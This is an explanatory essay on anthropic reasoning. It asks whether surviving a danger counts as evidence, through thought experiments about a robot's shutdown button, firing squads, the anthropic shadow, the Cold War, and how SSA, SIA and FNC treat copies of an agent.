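An agent that avoids the cliff can still change its overall belief about jumping. Surviving a walk leaves the odds between two hypotheses unchanged only if they make the same predictions about walking. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among three worlds: one where nothing is dangerous, one where only jumping kills, and one where jumping kills and each step of walking carries a 10% risk of death. Its credence that jumping kills starts at 67%. Surviving fifty steps without jumping all but eliminates the third world, and the credence falls to just over 50%.

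## Does survival count as evidence if nothing else could have been observed?

AIXI and the robot with the button both count each step they survive as evidence that they are safe. Some philosophers and risk researchers object that a survivor was bound to find that it had survived, so this finding should not change its opinion of how safe it is. If they are right, a robot that has survived a hundred presses knows no more about whether its button is safe than it did before the first.

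### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom shoot and miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, and Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose each of twelve marksmen misses one time in ten when aiming to kill, and the prisoner initially thought the probability of a plot to miss was one in a million. Twelve independent accidental misses have a probability of one in a trillion, so after the volley the odds are about a million to one in favour of a plot.

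The philosopher of science Elliott Sober rejected this inference. The prisoner can examine the result of the volley only if the marksmen miss, which is an observation selection effect. Sober held that the prisoner must allow for this effect by treating "I am alive to look" as background when comparing the hypotheses. Given that background, the prisoner is certain to observe their own survival, whether the marksmen missed because of a plot or by luck. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, and the odds stay at a million to one against a plot.

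Sober's main target was the argument that the universe must have a designer because its physical constants suit life. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) replies that Sober's reasoning would also forbid plainly correct inferences in everyday cases. It attributes the mistake to confusion about what an agent should treat as background when working out likelihoods. Sober's conclusion is odd because it means a bystander at the execution can infer a plot and the prisoner can't. The bystander could have seen the prisoner die, so no selection effect blocks the inference. The two would agree on every fact about the guns, the marksmen and the outcome, yet their odds of a plot would differ by a factor of a trillion.

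### Records that only survivors can read

The same objection has come up in assessments of real risks. When the Brookhaven laboratory in New York built a heavy-ion collider, a safety report considered whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. It concluded that if such a disaster was possible, natural events such as cosmic-ray collisions were far more likely to cause it. Life on Earth has survived these natural events for nearly four billion years, so the danger from the collider looks tiny.

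Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. They argued that our existence does not even rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and ours has been extremely lucky. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) treats this as a real flaw in the safety case and points out that the collider had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw.

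Tegmark and Bostrom then looked for evidence that didn't depend on our own survival. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and life could still have existed on Earth if one of the others had. This is like the engineer's evidence from watching other robots press their buttons. Such evidence fails for the decay of the vacuum of space to a lower energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it reached them.

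Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how rare vacuum decay must be. If decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, so most observers would live on early ones. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that this works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming. If a catastrophe merely destroys existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it forms. Vacuum decay would prevent planets from forming, but hostile robots looking for planets to colonise, another of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples, probably wouldn't.

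Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. They call the disasters that we could not find in our own past the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes us underestimate the risk of future ones. Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption in some period, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of every 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, and 5 have one that the inhabitants survive. Only 5 of the 55 planets with survivors, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past, while the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

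This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". A shutdown is this kind of event for the robot, so on their view its hundred survivals are no evidence about the button.

### Two fishing nets

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. His model, Supervolcano, has one Earthling in each generation until extinction. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack is the nth Earthling, for some large n. He knows Q and can tell from the rocks what fraction of generations had an eruption. Thomas claims that Jack should be confident that P is close to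 that fraction, exactly as if he were estimating a coin's bias from a long run of tosses.

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. She could not have caught a smaller one, so she learns little or nothing from her catch about how many small fish the pond has. Likewise, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past.

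Thomas then changes one detail. Suppose someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knows this. The big holes are now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She still could not have caught a small fish, because the holes are as big as before. So to work out how much she has learned, Sarah has to consider whether having this net is evidence about the fish, as well as whether her catch could have been different.

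Being the nth Earthling plays the same role for Jack as the net does for Sarah. Suppose every eruption is fatal, so that Q is zero. Once Jack knows he is the nth Earthling, the absence of eruptions gives him no further evidence, just as Sarah's catch gives her none once she knows the size of the holes. But a long line of Earthlings is much more likely if eruptions are rare, so his position in the line is evidence that P is low. The robot is in Jack's position, because it would be unlikely to reach a hundred presses if the button were dangerous.

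Burock (2005), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, also denies that observers are a special case. He thinks the structure of anthropic reasoning applies to any set of things, including fish, when it is uncertain how they were selected.

### From a coin to a volcano

An analogy can mislead in either direction, so Thomas also builds up to the volcano case in small steps, starting with an ordinary coin. Jacob tosses a coin many times and counts the heads to measure its bias. With enough tosses, he should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the fraction of heads he has seen.

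Next, Jacob's dog Gemma watches the tosses. She has a known chance of barking each time the coin lands heads, but she never barks. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent fatal ones. If the coin landed heads ten times and Gemma had a 0.1 probability of staying quiet each time, the probability of her silence was 0.1¹⁰, whatever the coin's bias. So once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias.

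In the third case, Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens anybody, and studies the Earth's eruptions from there. Her existence doesn't depend on the eruptions, but they affect how many people ever live, whereas Gemma's barking did not. Thomas now needs the premise that if Jill supposes the chance of an eruption is p, then before seeing the record she should expect each eruption with credence p. People normally reason about chances this way. But some philosophers start from an imaginary reasoner who doesn't yet know who they are, and for such a reasoner the number of people can matter. Thomas replies that we shouldn't need a theory of that strange situation to reason about coins in the ordinary way.

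The final step is from Jill to Jack. They can share the whole history of both planets, including the fact that Jack and Jill exist and where each stands in line. The only difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves only these two possibilities open, and Thomas holds that they are equally likely. Learning which one is true then can't favour one value of P over another, so if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

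Thomas admits that the premise about Jill is the most open to dispute. The step from Jill to Jack is much harder to reject, and it removes the shadow because Jack, unlike Jill, could not have discovered a fatal eruption. A defender of the shadow must say that Jack may take his own existence for granted before he compares the hypotheses. But Jack cannot know without looking that the Earth has had no fatal eruptions. He learns this by learning that he is an Earthling, and for all he could have known in advance, he might have been a Martian.

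### Two effects that cancel

Thomas argues that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. He also argues that, given that survival, the observed frequency of these events is evidence that their true rate is higher than observed. He concludes that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

We can check this with the figures that produced the factor of 5.5. Suppose Jack is in the eleventh generation, has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption, and finds one eruption in the record. He compares two hypotheses, that the true chance of an eruption is 1/2 per generation and that it is 1/11.

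| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| One head in eleven tosses of a coin | 0.54% | 38.6% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who looks only at the second row will conclude that the true rate is much higher than the recorded one. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the same mistake as trusting a negative medical test without asking how common the disease is. With both pieces of evidence, Jack's odds match those of someone who simply tossed a coin.

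Ćirković and colleagues are still right that survivors of a dangerous world see too few disasters. If the true chance is 1/2, survivors will typically find eruptions in about one generation in eleven, and their estimates will be too low. But Jack knows only what he found, not the true chance, and worlds with a chance near 1/11 produce far more records like his than worlds with a chance of 1/2. Similarly, the robots that survived ten presses of a dangerous button underestimated the danger, although the estimates of all the surviving robots, taken together, were well calibrated.

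The more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* itself agrees with Thomas. Ćirković and colleagues consider N periods, each with a chance α of a disaster, and let β be the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that an observer exists and finds k disasters in the past is proportional to

αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

The part of the formula containing α is the same as for a coin that lands heads k times in N tosses. With a uniform prior, the expected value of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession with no correction for the shadow. There is no correction because the formula includes the probability that the observer exists, rather than taking existence as given.

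### The missing factor

When an agent compares two hypotheses, its survival and the rest of its record enter Bayes' rule separately:

new odds = old odds × (ratio of the chances of surviving) × (ratio of the chances of the rest of the record, given survival)

For the robot that compares a hazard of one in six with no hazard, the first ratio is 5/6 for each survival and the second is always 1. If the robot also sets the first ratio to 1, its belief will stay at the original 50% however many times it survives.

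Sober makes this replacement by conditioning each hypothesis on there being someone to observe the result. Survival is certain given survival, so it can no longer favor one hypothesis over another. But any evidence is certain given itself. A robot could also condition on the lamp having come up green and conclude that the green light is no evidence about the lamp, and an agent that treated all its evidence this way would never learn anything.

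Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which is a million times more probable if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that a species might need a long time to develop before it could study its own past, so they took it as given that humans lasted that long. In the extreme case where this development takes the whole 200,000 years, their adjusted likelihood is 1 whatever the risk, so survival provides no evidence about the risk. Thomas objects that lasting that long is itself evidence of a low risk, and including this evidence restores the factor of a million.

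He makes the same correction to Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation. If we count the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, the lower limit on the average time between such events rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. In this case, whether we count survival as evidence changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

An agent should not update on its survival if its prior already accounts for it. If an engineer sets the robot's prior after reading its record of a hundred safe presses, the robot must not update on those presses, because that would count them twice.

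The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives another argument for updating on survival, based on which rule an agent should choose before the danger arrives. Suppose a cyclist falls, hits the ground, stays conscious, and wonders how far to raise their credence that the helmet works. If they had been knocked out, they could not have updated at all. Pruss proves that, under some technical assumptions, an agent expects to be most accurate if it plans to update by Bayes' rule whenever it is still able to. The proof requires a measure of accuracy that rewards honest credences, such as the squared error used for the robots earlier, and assumes that the choice of rule doesn't affect what happens in the cases where the agent can't think. The cyclist should therefore raise their credence exactly as much as a bystander with the same prior.

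Pruss's theorem applies to agents that exist before the danger, but he leaves open whether someone can update on having come into existence. This matters for disasters that happened before they were born. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes a popular argument that nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in 99% of possible worlds during the 1960s and you would still have been born in one of the others. If all those worlds really exist, some contain survivors whether or not nuclear war was likely, so the fact that somebody survived is poor evidence of how likely it was. How much you learn from being one of the survivors depends partly on whether you use SSA or SIA.

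### What a survival record leaves open

Survival can count as evidence, but it is easy to misread. In one of Thomas's examples, David seeks out ten people over a hundred years old who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have good evidence. An engineer who interviews only the robots that are still running makes David's mistake, but a robot that has counted its own presses from the start does not, because nobody selected it for having survived.

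A survival record can also be strong evidence about the whole system but weak evidence about its parts. Suppose each press of the button tosses two hidden coins, and the robot shuts down only if both land tails. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. At the start, the chance that both are fair is 25%, and the chance that the first press shuts the robot down is 6.25%. After ten survivals, the chance that both are fair is 1.8%, and the chance that the next press shuts the robot down is 0.5%. But the robot's credence that the first coin is fair falls only from 50% to 35%, and it can never fall below a third. Survival is evidence only against both coins being fair, because one fair coin can't cause a shutdown on its own. If shutdown required ten such coins to all land tails, the robot's credence that any particular one is fair would stay above 49.9% however long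 it survived.

Suppose the robot can see the coins. In ten presses, the first coin lands tails three times and the second four times, but never both together. Both coins must be fair, so the next press has a 25% chance of shutting the robot down. That is four times the chance it started with, even though it has survived every press. The robot's mortality plays no part in the calculation, which would be the same if two tails rang a bell instead of shutting it down.

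If only the first coin is visible, surviving a press on which it lands tails is evidence about the hidden coin, because the robot then survives only if the hidden coin lands heads. Surviving three such presses reduces the robot's credence that the hidden coin is fair from 50% to 11%. Surviving a press on which the visible coin lands heads is no evidence about the hidden coin, since the robot would have survived either way.

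These calculations assume that the coins land independently. Suppose two visible coins each landed tails on 50 of 100 presses, but never on the same press. Independent tosses would produce that pattern about once in 10²⁹ tries. The robot should then suspect that something is preventing both coins from landing tails together, much as the prisoner suspects a plot.

Ćirković and colleagues find a similar difference between quiet records and near misses. In their model, an observer who has seen no disasters has no information about how lethal disasters are, and each disaster survived lowers the estimated lethality. With their uniform priors and four periods, the expected chance that a disaster is lethal is 50% after no disasters and 25% after two. But two disasters in four periods also show that disasters are common, so the chance of a fatal one in the next period is higher after two survived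 disasters (12.5%) than after none (8.3%).

Danger may also build up unseen. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) argues from the anthropic shadow that we are more likely to live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue and surprisingly small human actions could set it off. If Thomas is right, the shadow gives us no reason to think such a world more likely, and our survival is evidence against it to the extent that the catastrophe could already have happened by itself. However, a long record of survival is not evidence against a danger that needs a new trigger. If each press winds a spring that is harmless until someone opens the casing, a hundred safe presses are as likely with the spring as without it.

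## Where do theories of anthropic reasoning disagree about shutdown?

Thomas argues, without relying on SSA or SIA, that survival counts as evidence, but the strength of that evidence can depend on which of the two assumptions an agent uses. Both give the same answer about a danger that a lone agent has survived, provided its future would be equally long either way. But their estimates of how long the agent will last can differ by a factor of a thousand, and they can lead to different conclusions for a survivor when many copies of it faced the same danger.

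### How the two assumptions count observers

Under both assumptions, a reasoner starts with a prior credence in each way the whole world might be, then adjusts it by counting observers. Neal puts the rules into formulas. For any possible world, let D be the number of observers whose evidence matches the reasoner's, and let C be the number of observers in the reference class. Then

SSA: new weight of a world = prior × D ÷ C

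SIA: new weight of a world = prior × D

and the reasoner rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

For example, an engineer tosses a fair coin and builds ten robots whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, all ten have green lamps. If it lands tails, one has a green lamp and nine have red ones. A robot that sees its own green lamp compares the fraction of robots with green lamps under SSA (10/10 for heads, 1/10 for tails) and the number under SIA (10 for heads, 1 for tails). Either way, its odds are 10 to 1 for heads.

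Some authors describe SIA as an addition to SSA rather than a rival. Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* treats it as a boost to each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it contains. The boost multiplies a world's weight by C, and SSA then multiplies it by D ÷ C, so C cancels and leaves the formula above. A reasoner who uses SIA therefore gets the same answer from every reference class that includes everyone with matching evidence.

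### Surviving the Cold War

Suppose the Cold War was equally likely to have been very dangerous, with a 1% chance that humanity would survive, or fairly safe, with a 90% chance. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone living after the war wonders which kind of war it was.

Two possible worlds fit the reasoner's evidence. The world in which humanity survived a dangerous war has a prior of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The world in which it survived a fairly safe one has a prior of 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Each contains two billion people, one billion of whom live after the war. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, the reasoner multiplies both priors by one half, and under SIA, by one billion. The ratio stays the same under either theory, so the odds are 90 to 1 that the war was fairly safe.

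The two assumptions differ for someone who doesn't yet know whether they live before or after the war. Under SSA, their credence in a dangerous war is 50%. Under SIA, it is 35%, because a dangerous war usually leaves a world with only half as many people. If they learn that they live after the war, they should lower their credence to 1.1% under both assumptions.

The agreement doesn't depend on these figures. If all the worlds that remain possible have the same number of observers in the reference class, dividing by that number cannot change their relative weights. Here even a class that contained only people living after the war would give 90 to 1, since D ÷ C would be 1 in both worlds. To keep the odds even, as the anthropic shadow requires, someone would have to discard the 1% and the 90% and return to the prior, which neither SSA nor SIA allows.

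### A thousand steps or a million

Now consider an agent at step 100 that will run for either 1,000 or 1,000,000 steps. It started out thinking the two lifetimes equally likely, and nothing it has observed so far favours either. Suppose it uses SSA with all the steps of its own life as the reference class, so that each step counts as one observer. The probability of being at step 100 is then 1 in 1,000 if its life is short and 1 in 1,000,000 if its life is long, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the short life.

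Under SIA the odds stay even, because both lives contain one step 100. We can also reach this answer in two stages. Before the agent looks at its step counter, SIA gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the long life, because it has 1,000 times as many steps at which the agent could find itself. Reading "100" on the counter then shifts the odds toward the short life by the same factor, making them even again.

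SSA's answer applies the doomsday argument to a single agent. The physicist Brandon Carter originated the argument, which was about humanity, and John Leslie developed it at length. Bostrom and Ćirković put the reader at roughly the 70 billionth position in the sequence of all humans. That position is a thousand times more probable if there will be 200 billion humans in all than if there will be 200 trillion. Under SSA, anyone who learns their position should therefore multiply their odds of early extinction by a thousand.

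The French mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye noticed that the argument seems to apply to a person's own lifespan too. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that someone who had known about the argument for one minute should then expect to die before finishing Korb and Oliver's article. Bostrom replies in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that the argument only shifts the odds, and the final odds also depend on the prior. A person's prior should reflect their health and how long people usually live. If the agent's maintenance plan had made a long life 10,000 times more likely than a short one, the odds after applying SSA would still be 10 to 1 in favor of the long life.

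The same shift can outweigh a survival record. The robot in the earlier example began evenly split between a hazard of one in six per press and no hazard, and after it survived ten presses, Bayes' rule gave it a credence of 14% in the hazard. Suppose it counts one step before the first press and one after each press it survives, and that engineers retire every robot after 1,000 steps. Its present step is one of a thousand if the button is harmless, but a sizeable part of its life if the button is dangerous, because it can then expect to survive only about five more presses.

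The robot's credence in the hazard is now 92% under SSA over its own steps, but still 14% under SIA. Surviving still favours safety under SSA, but the odds at the first step are 358 to 1 for the hazard, and they take about twenty survivals to fall to even. So the theories' agreement about the Cold War depended on assuming that the survivors' future would be equally long whichever kind of war they had survived.

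### Coins that nobody has tossed yet

Under SSA, the consequences of a future event can change how likely an agent should think that event is. Suppose that at step 100 an operator is about to toss a fair coin. Heads will shut the agent down at once, and tails will let it run to step 1,000,000. The agent should give odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of heads under SSA over its own steps, but even odds under SIA.

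*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* uses cases like this to argue for SIA. In one, a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If humanity would otherwise have a long and populous future, a reasoner who accepts the doomsday argument should expect a 47. In another, from Bostrom, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, Adam can then be almost certain that a deer will appear.

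Bostrom accepted this result about Adam, arguing that any method of probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that the objection is that Adam has no good reason to be confident, not that he might turn out to be wrong. The case of the agent facing the coin supports this reply, because the agent has excellent evidence that the coin is fair, and its only reason to expect heads is that tails would give it a long life.

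SIA does allow similar inferences about the past. If a lottery a century ago decided whether a few people or a great many would exist, someone alive today who doesn't know their place in the sequence should suspect that the larger number was drawn. This is less strange than the inference about the coin, because we often infer past events from their present effects. For example, we infer that Caesar crossed the Rubicon from records we would be unlikely to find if he hadn't.

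### Which observers belong in the class

The odds of 1,000 to 1 for a short life also depend on leaving other machines out of the reference class. Suppose the agent knows that 1,000 other machines will each run for a million steps, and it counts their steps too. The class then contains about a billion steps whether the agent's own life is short or long, so the odds fall to about 1.001 to 1, even though nothing about the agent or its prospects has changed.

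Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no difference once the class is large enough. Their argument uses proportions instead of group sizes. A step's share of all machines' steps equals its share of the agent's own steps multiplied by the agent's share of all steps. If the agent's share of all steps is independent of how long it lasts, widening the class doesn't change what the agent should believe about its lifetime. But here the other machines' lifetimes are fixed, so a longer life gives the agent a larger share. In the wider class, this almost exactly offsets the evidence for a short life, so the choice of class does matter.

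Adjusting the prior doesn't solve the problem either. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom imagines someone who gives humanity a 25% chance of dying out before 2100. This person is also convinced that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same time as everyone else. The reference class could be all humans or only the people who know this fact. Starting from the same 25%, the two classes give different probabilities that humanity will die out before 2100.

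The example of the 1,000 other machines shows that SSA gives nearly the same answer as SIA if the reference class is broad and the hypotheses hardly affect its size. Neal finds a similar effect when the class includes many intelligent species. If you know how the total populations of species vary, SSA leads you to expect to belong to a populous one, which cancels the doomsday shift, but the shift remains if you are unsure how long intelligent species typically last.

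The same goes for machines. If an agent knows that half of all machines run for 1,000 steps and half for 1,000,000, then at step 100 it should give even odds to having the short or the long lifetime. If instead it knows that all machines have the same lifetime but not which of the two, the odds return to 1,000 to 1 in favor of the short one. SSA with a broad reference class therefore removes the alarming conclusion about one machine among many, but not about machines in general.

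Bostrom offers another way to avoid the doomsday shift in *Observation Selection Theory*. He applies SSA to observer-moments and lets different moments of the same observer have different reference classes. An agent at step 100 could then avoid the shift by leaving its later steps out of its reference class. Bostrom doesn't claim that the agent must choose this class. He expects the choice to remain partly subjective, as many Bayesians accept that the choice of a prior does.

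### A thousand copies

An agent that is one of many copies raises a different problem, because some copies may be certain to survive. Suppose engineers put 1,000 copies of a program through a dangerous test. Ten copies survive under the high-hazard hypothesis, and 900 survive under the low-hazard hypothesis. A surviving copy knows all this and gave the two hypotheses equal probability before the test.

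Under SIA, the agent compares 900 survivors with 10 and gets odds of 90 to 1 for the low hazard. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains one moment before the test for every copy and one moment after it for every survivor, the moments after the test make up 10 of the 1,010 moments under the high hazard and 900 of the 1,900 under the low hazard. The odds are then about 48 to 1 for the low hazard. If the class contains only the moments after the test, the shares are 10/10 and 900/900, so the odds stay even and survival is not evidence for either hazard.

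A class of survivors didn't have this effect in the Cold War example because a dangerous war would probably have left no survivors, so the existence of any survivors was evidence that the war was safe. But some of the 1,000 copies survive under either hypothesis. Even a lone agent would be in the same position as the copies if quantum mechanics made every outcome happen in some branch of the world.

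The odds of 48 to 1 also depend on how long the survivors keep running. If each survivor has 99 moments after the test instead of one, the odds drop to about 2 to 1. Survivors' moments then make up about half of the class even if the hazard is high, so finding oneself among them is much less surprising. As survivors run even longer, the odds approach 1 to 1. An agent that counts each copy once, however long it runs, gets 90 to 1 under SSA as well.

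A reference class containing only survivors is hard to defend, because the same kind of restriction would stop an agent from learning about anything else. Suppose the test harmlessly turns on a green lamp in 10 of the 1,000 copies under one hypothesis and in 900 under another. A copy with a green lamp should favour the hypothesis with 900. But if its reference class contains only copies with green lamps, its odds stay even.

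*Observation Selection Theory* rejects the narrowest possible reference class, which contains only observers who cannot tell themselves apart, because it makes some relevant evidence count for nothing. In one example, three people are in three rooms. Under one theory two of them have black beards, and under the other only one does. Someone who discovers that their own beard is black should favour the first theory by 2 to 1, but under SSA with the narrowest class their odds don't change. The chapter adds that this class would make cosmology impossible. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation by error or chance, so a scientist needs to ask what share of observers would make a given observation under each theory.

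Neal tests rules like these by imagining a companion who has the same information. Suppose the engineers assign one of themselves to each copy before the test. A copy has a 1% chance of surviving under the high hazard and a 90% chance under the low one, so an engineer whose copy survives has odds of 90 to 1 for the low hazard. The copy and the engineer can tell each other everything they know, so it is hard to see why their odds should differ. Under SIA, the copy's odds are also 90 to 1.

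Under SSA, the copy and the engineer can also agree, but only if they use the same reference class and it includes them both. If the class contains one moment before and one moment after the test for each engineer and each surviving copy, plus one moment before it for each copy that shuts down, both get odds of about 69 to 1. Adding bystanders to the class brings the odds closer to 90 to 1. This agreement between a survivor and an onlooker seems to me a stronger reason for using SIA than that it avoids the doomsday argument, because the agreement rests on ordinary evidence about a test.

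### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković illustrate the usual complaint that SIA favours heavily populated universes by imagining physicists with two equally plausible theories. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

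Ken Olum, who defended SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories began with equal credence. But he suggested that a theory may deserve less credence the larger the universe it proposes. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that cosmologists show no preference for small universes. They also describe a second pair of theories that agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers fill it, so a penalty for size wouldn't favor either one. In this version, the philosopher loses a bet against the physicists and is still confident enough to bet again.

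SIA can lead a surviving program to the same kind of presumptuous conclusion. Suppose the program starts with a credence of 999 in 1,000 that there were 1,000 copies and a low hazard, which leaves 900 survivors, and 1 in 1,000 that there were a billion copies and a high hazard, which leaves ten million. Under SIA, the far-fetched second hypothesis is favored by about 11 to 1, so the program concludes that the test was very dangerous. Under SSA, if the program counts each copy once, the odds are about 90,000 to 1 that the hazard was low.

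SSA is most attractive here because it lets an agent learn from the share of copies that survive without also inferring from its own existence how many copies there are. *Is Many Likelier than Few* finds the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that anyone who wants to reject the doomsday argument needs a way to do so without SIA.

Defenders of SIA reply that SSA is just as presumptuous. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives an example in which archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived. A philosopher who uses SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because it would make it too improbable that we live so late. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) likewise treats the doomsday argument as the presumptuous philosopher's mistake in reverse, and adds that someone who applies the argument to themselves can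 end up a solipsist. A reasoner can also limit SIA's presumptuousness by not being certain of SIA, since a few failed predictions should then make them doubt it.

Neal distinguishes two versions of the philosopher's case. If the theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in the density of observers, he thinks companions support the preference for more observers. If the theories differ on size, he finds no clear answer. The example with 1,000 copies resembles the density version, since the number of copies is fixed and only the share that survives is in doubt. An engineer assigned to each copy can confirm the odds of 90 to 1. The guess that there might be a billion copies resembles the size version, and assigning engineers doesn't settle it, because a billion copies would mean a billion engineers. SIA is therefore better supported when an agent knows how many copies faced the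 danger.

### Somebody with exactly these memories

Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), doesn't use a reference class. An agent updates on everything it remembers, down to the most trivial detail, but treats this evidence only as showing that somebody with those memories exists, not which observer the agent is. Neal's main argument for FNC is that it follows from a rule Bayesians already accept, to use all the available evidence. Conditioning on irrelevant details leaves the answer unchanged.

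In the copies example, let ε be the chance that any given survivor has exactly the memories that this one has, and suppose the survivors' memories vary independently. With n survivors,

chance that somebody has these memories = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is tiny, this is about n × ε. The agent then compares 900ε with 10ε and gets odds of 90 to 1 for the low hazard, as under SIA. If the survivors are exact duplicates, ε is 1, so somebody with these memories is certain to exist under both hypotheses and the odds stay even. If ε is one in a hundred, the odds are about 10 to 1.

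Neal considers exact duplicates of humans too unlikely to matter. He estimates that a brain could hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, while the observable universe could have contained at most about 10⁴² observers. But two copies of a program that start in the same state and receive the same percepts will have the same memories. If the engineers gave each copy a random twenty-digit number to remember, a survivor's odds under FNC would rise from even to 90 to 1. It is odd that remembering a number unrelated to the hazard should change the odds so much.

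With a single agent, FNC gives the same answers as SIA. An agent with memories of surviving is 90 times more likely to exist if the danger had a 90% survival rate than if it had a 1% rate. An agent with the memories of step 100 exists whether it will run for 1,000 steps or 1,000,000, so FNC also avoids the doomsday argument.

Brewer and colleagues object that FNC is presumptuous in the same way as SIA. They imagine a reasoner who knows only that she exists, and whose prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet spans many orders of magnitude. Under FNC, she becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is greater than one in a thousand. Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, multiplies the probability that somebody with her memories exists by the probability that she is that observer rather than another member of the reference class. She then learns only that she probably isn't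 in a universe where observers were unlikely to arise at all. But the extra factor brings back the doomsday argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept as a modest shift towards smaller populations.

The table gives the odds under each theory for the three main examples. In the column for a single danger, the agent's future is equally long under both hypotheses.

| Theory | One agent survives a danger with a 1% or 90% survival rate | An agent at step 100 will run for 1,000 or 1,000,000 steps | One of 1,000 copies survives, along with 9 or 899 others |
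|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 for low hazard | Even | 90 to 1 for low hazard |
| SSA, counting every moment of the agent or its copies | 90 to 1 for low hazard | 1,000 to 1 for the short life | 48 to 1 for low hazard |
| SSA, counting a vast number of other observers as well | 90 to 1 for low hazard | Almost even | Almost 90 to 1 for low hazard |
| SSA, counting only observers with the same evidence | 90 to 1 for low hazard | Even | Even |
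| FNC, if every copy has different memories | 90 to 1 for low hazard | Even | 90 to 1 for low hazard |
| FNC, if the surviving copies are exact duplicates | 90 to 1 for low hazard | Even | Even |

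## Should an agent expect always to find itself still running?

The robot can receive percepts only while it is running, so whenever it checks, it will find itself running. It doesn't follow that the robot should expect to keep running regardless of what its button does. This question is about the future, whereas the arguments so far were about what an agent can learn from having survived.

### Two probabilities

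Suppose the robot keeps a log and writes "still running" in it every day at noon. It can be certain that every entry will be true, but that gives it no reason to think there will be an entry tomorrow. In general,

probability of a next percept = (probability that any percept comes) × (probability of that percept, given that one comes)

The first factor is 1 minus the hazard. The second factor is always 1 for "I am running", because every possible percept shows the robot that it is running. With a hazard of one in six, the robot therefore has a 5/6 chance of finding itself running after the next press and a 16% chance after ten presses. Solomonoff normalisation keeps only the second factor, which would be 1 whether the button were harmless or deadly 99 times in 100, so the result does not depend on how dangerous the button is.

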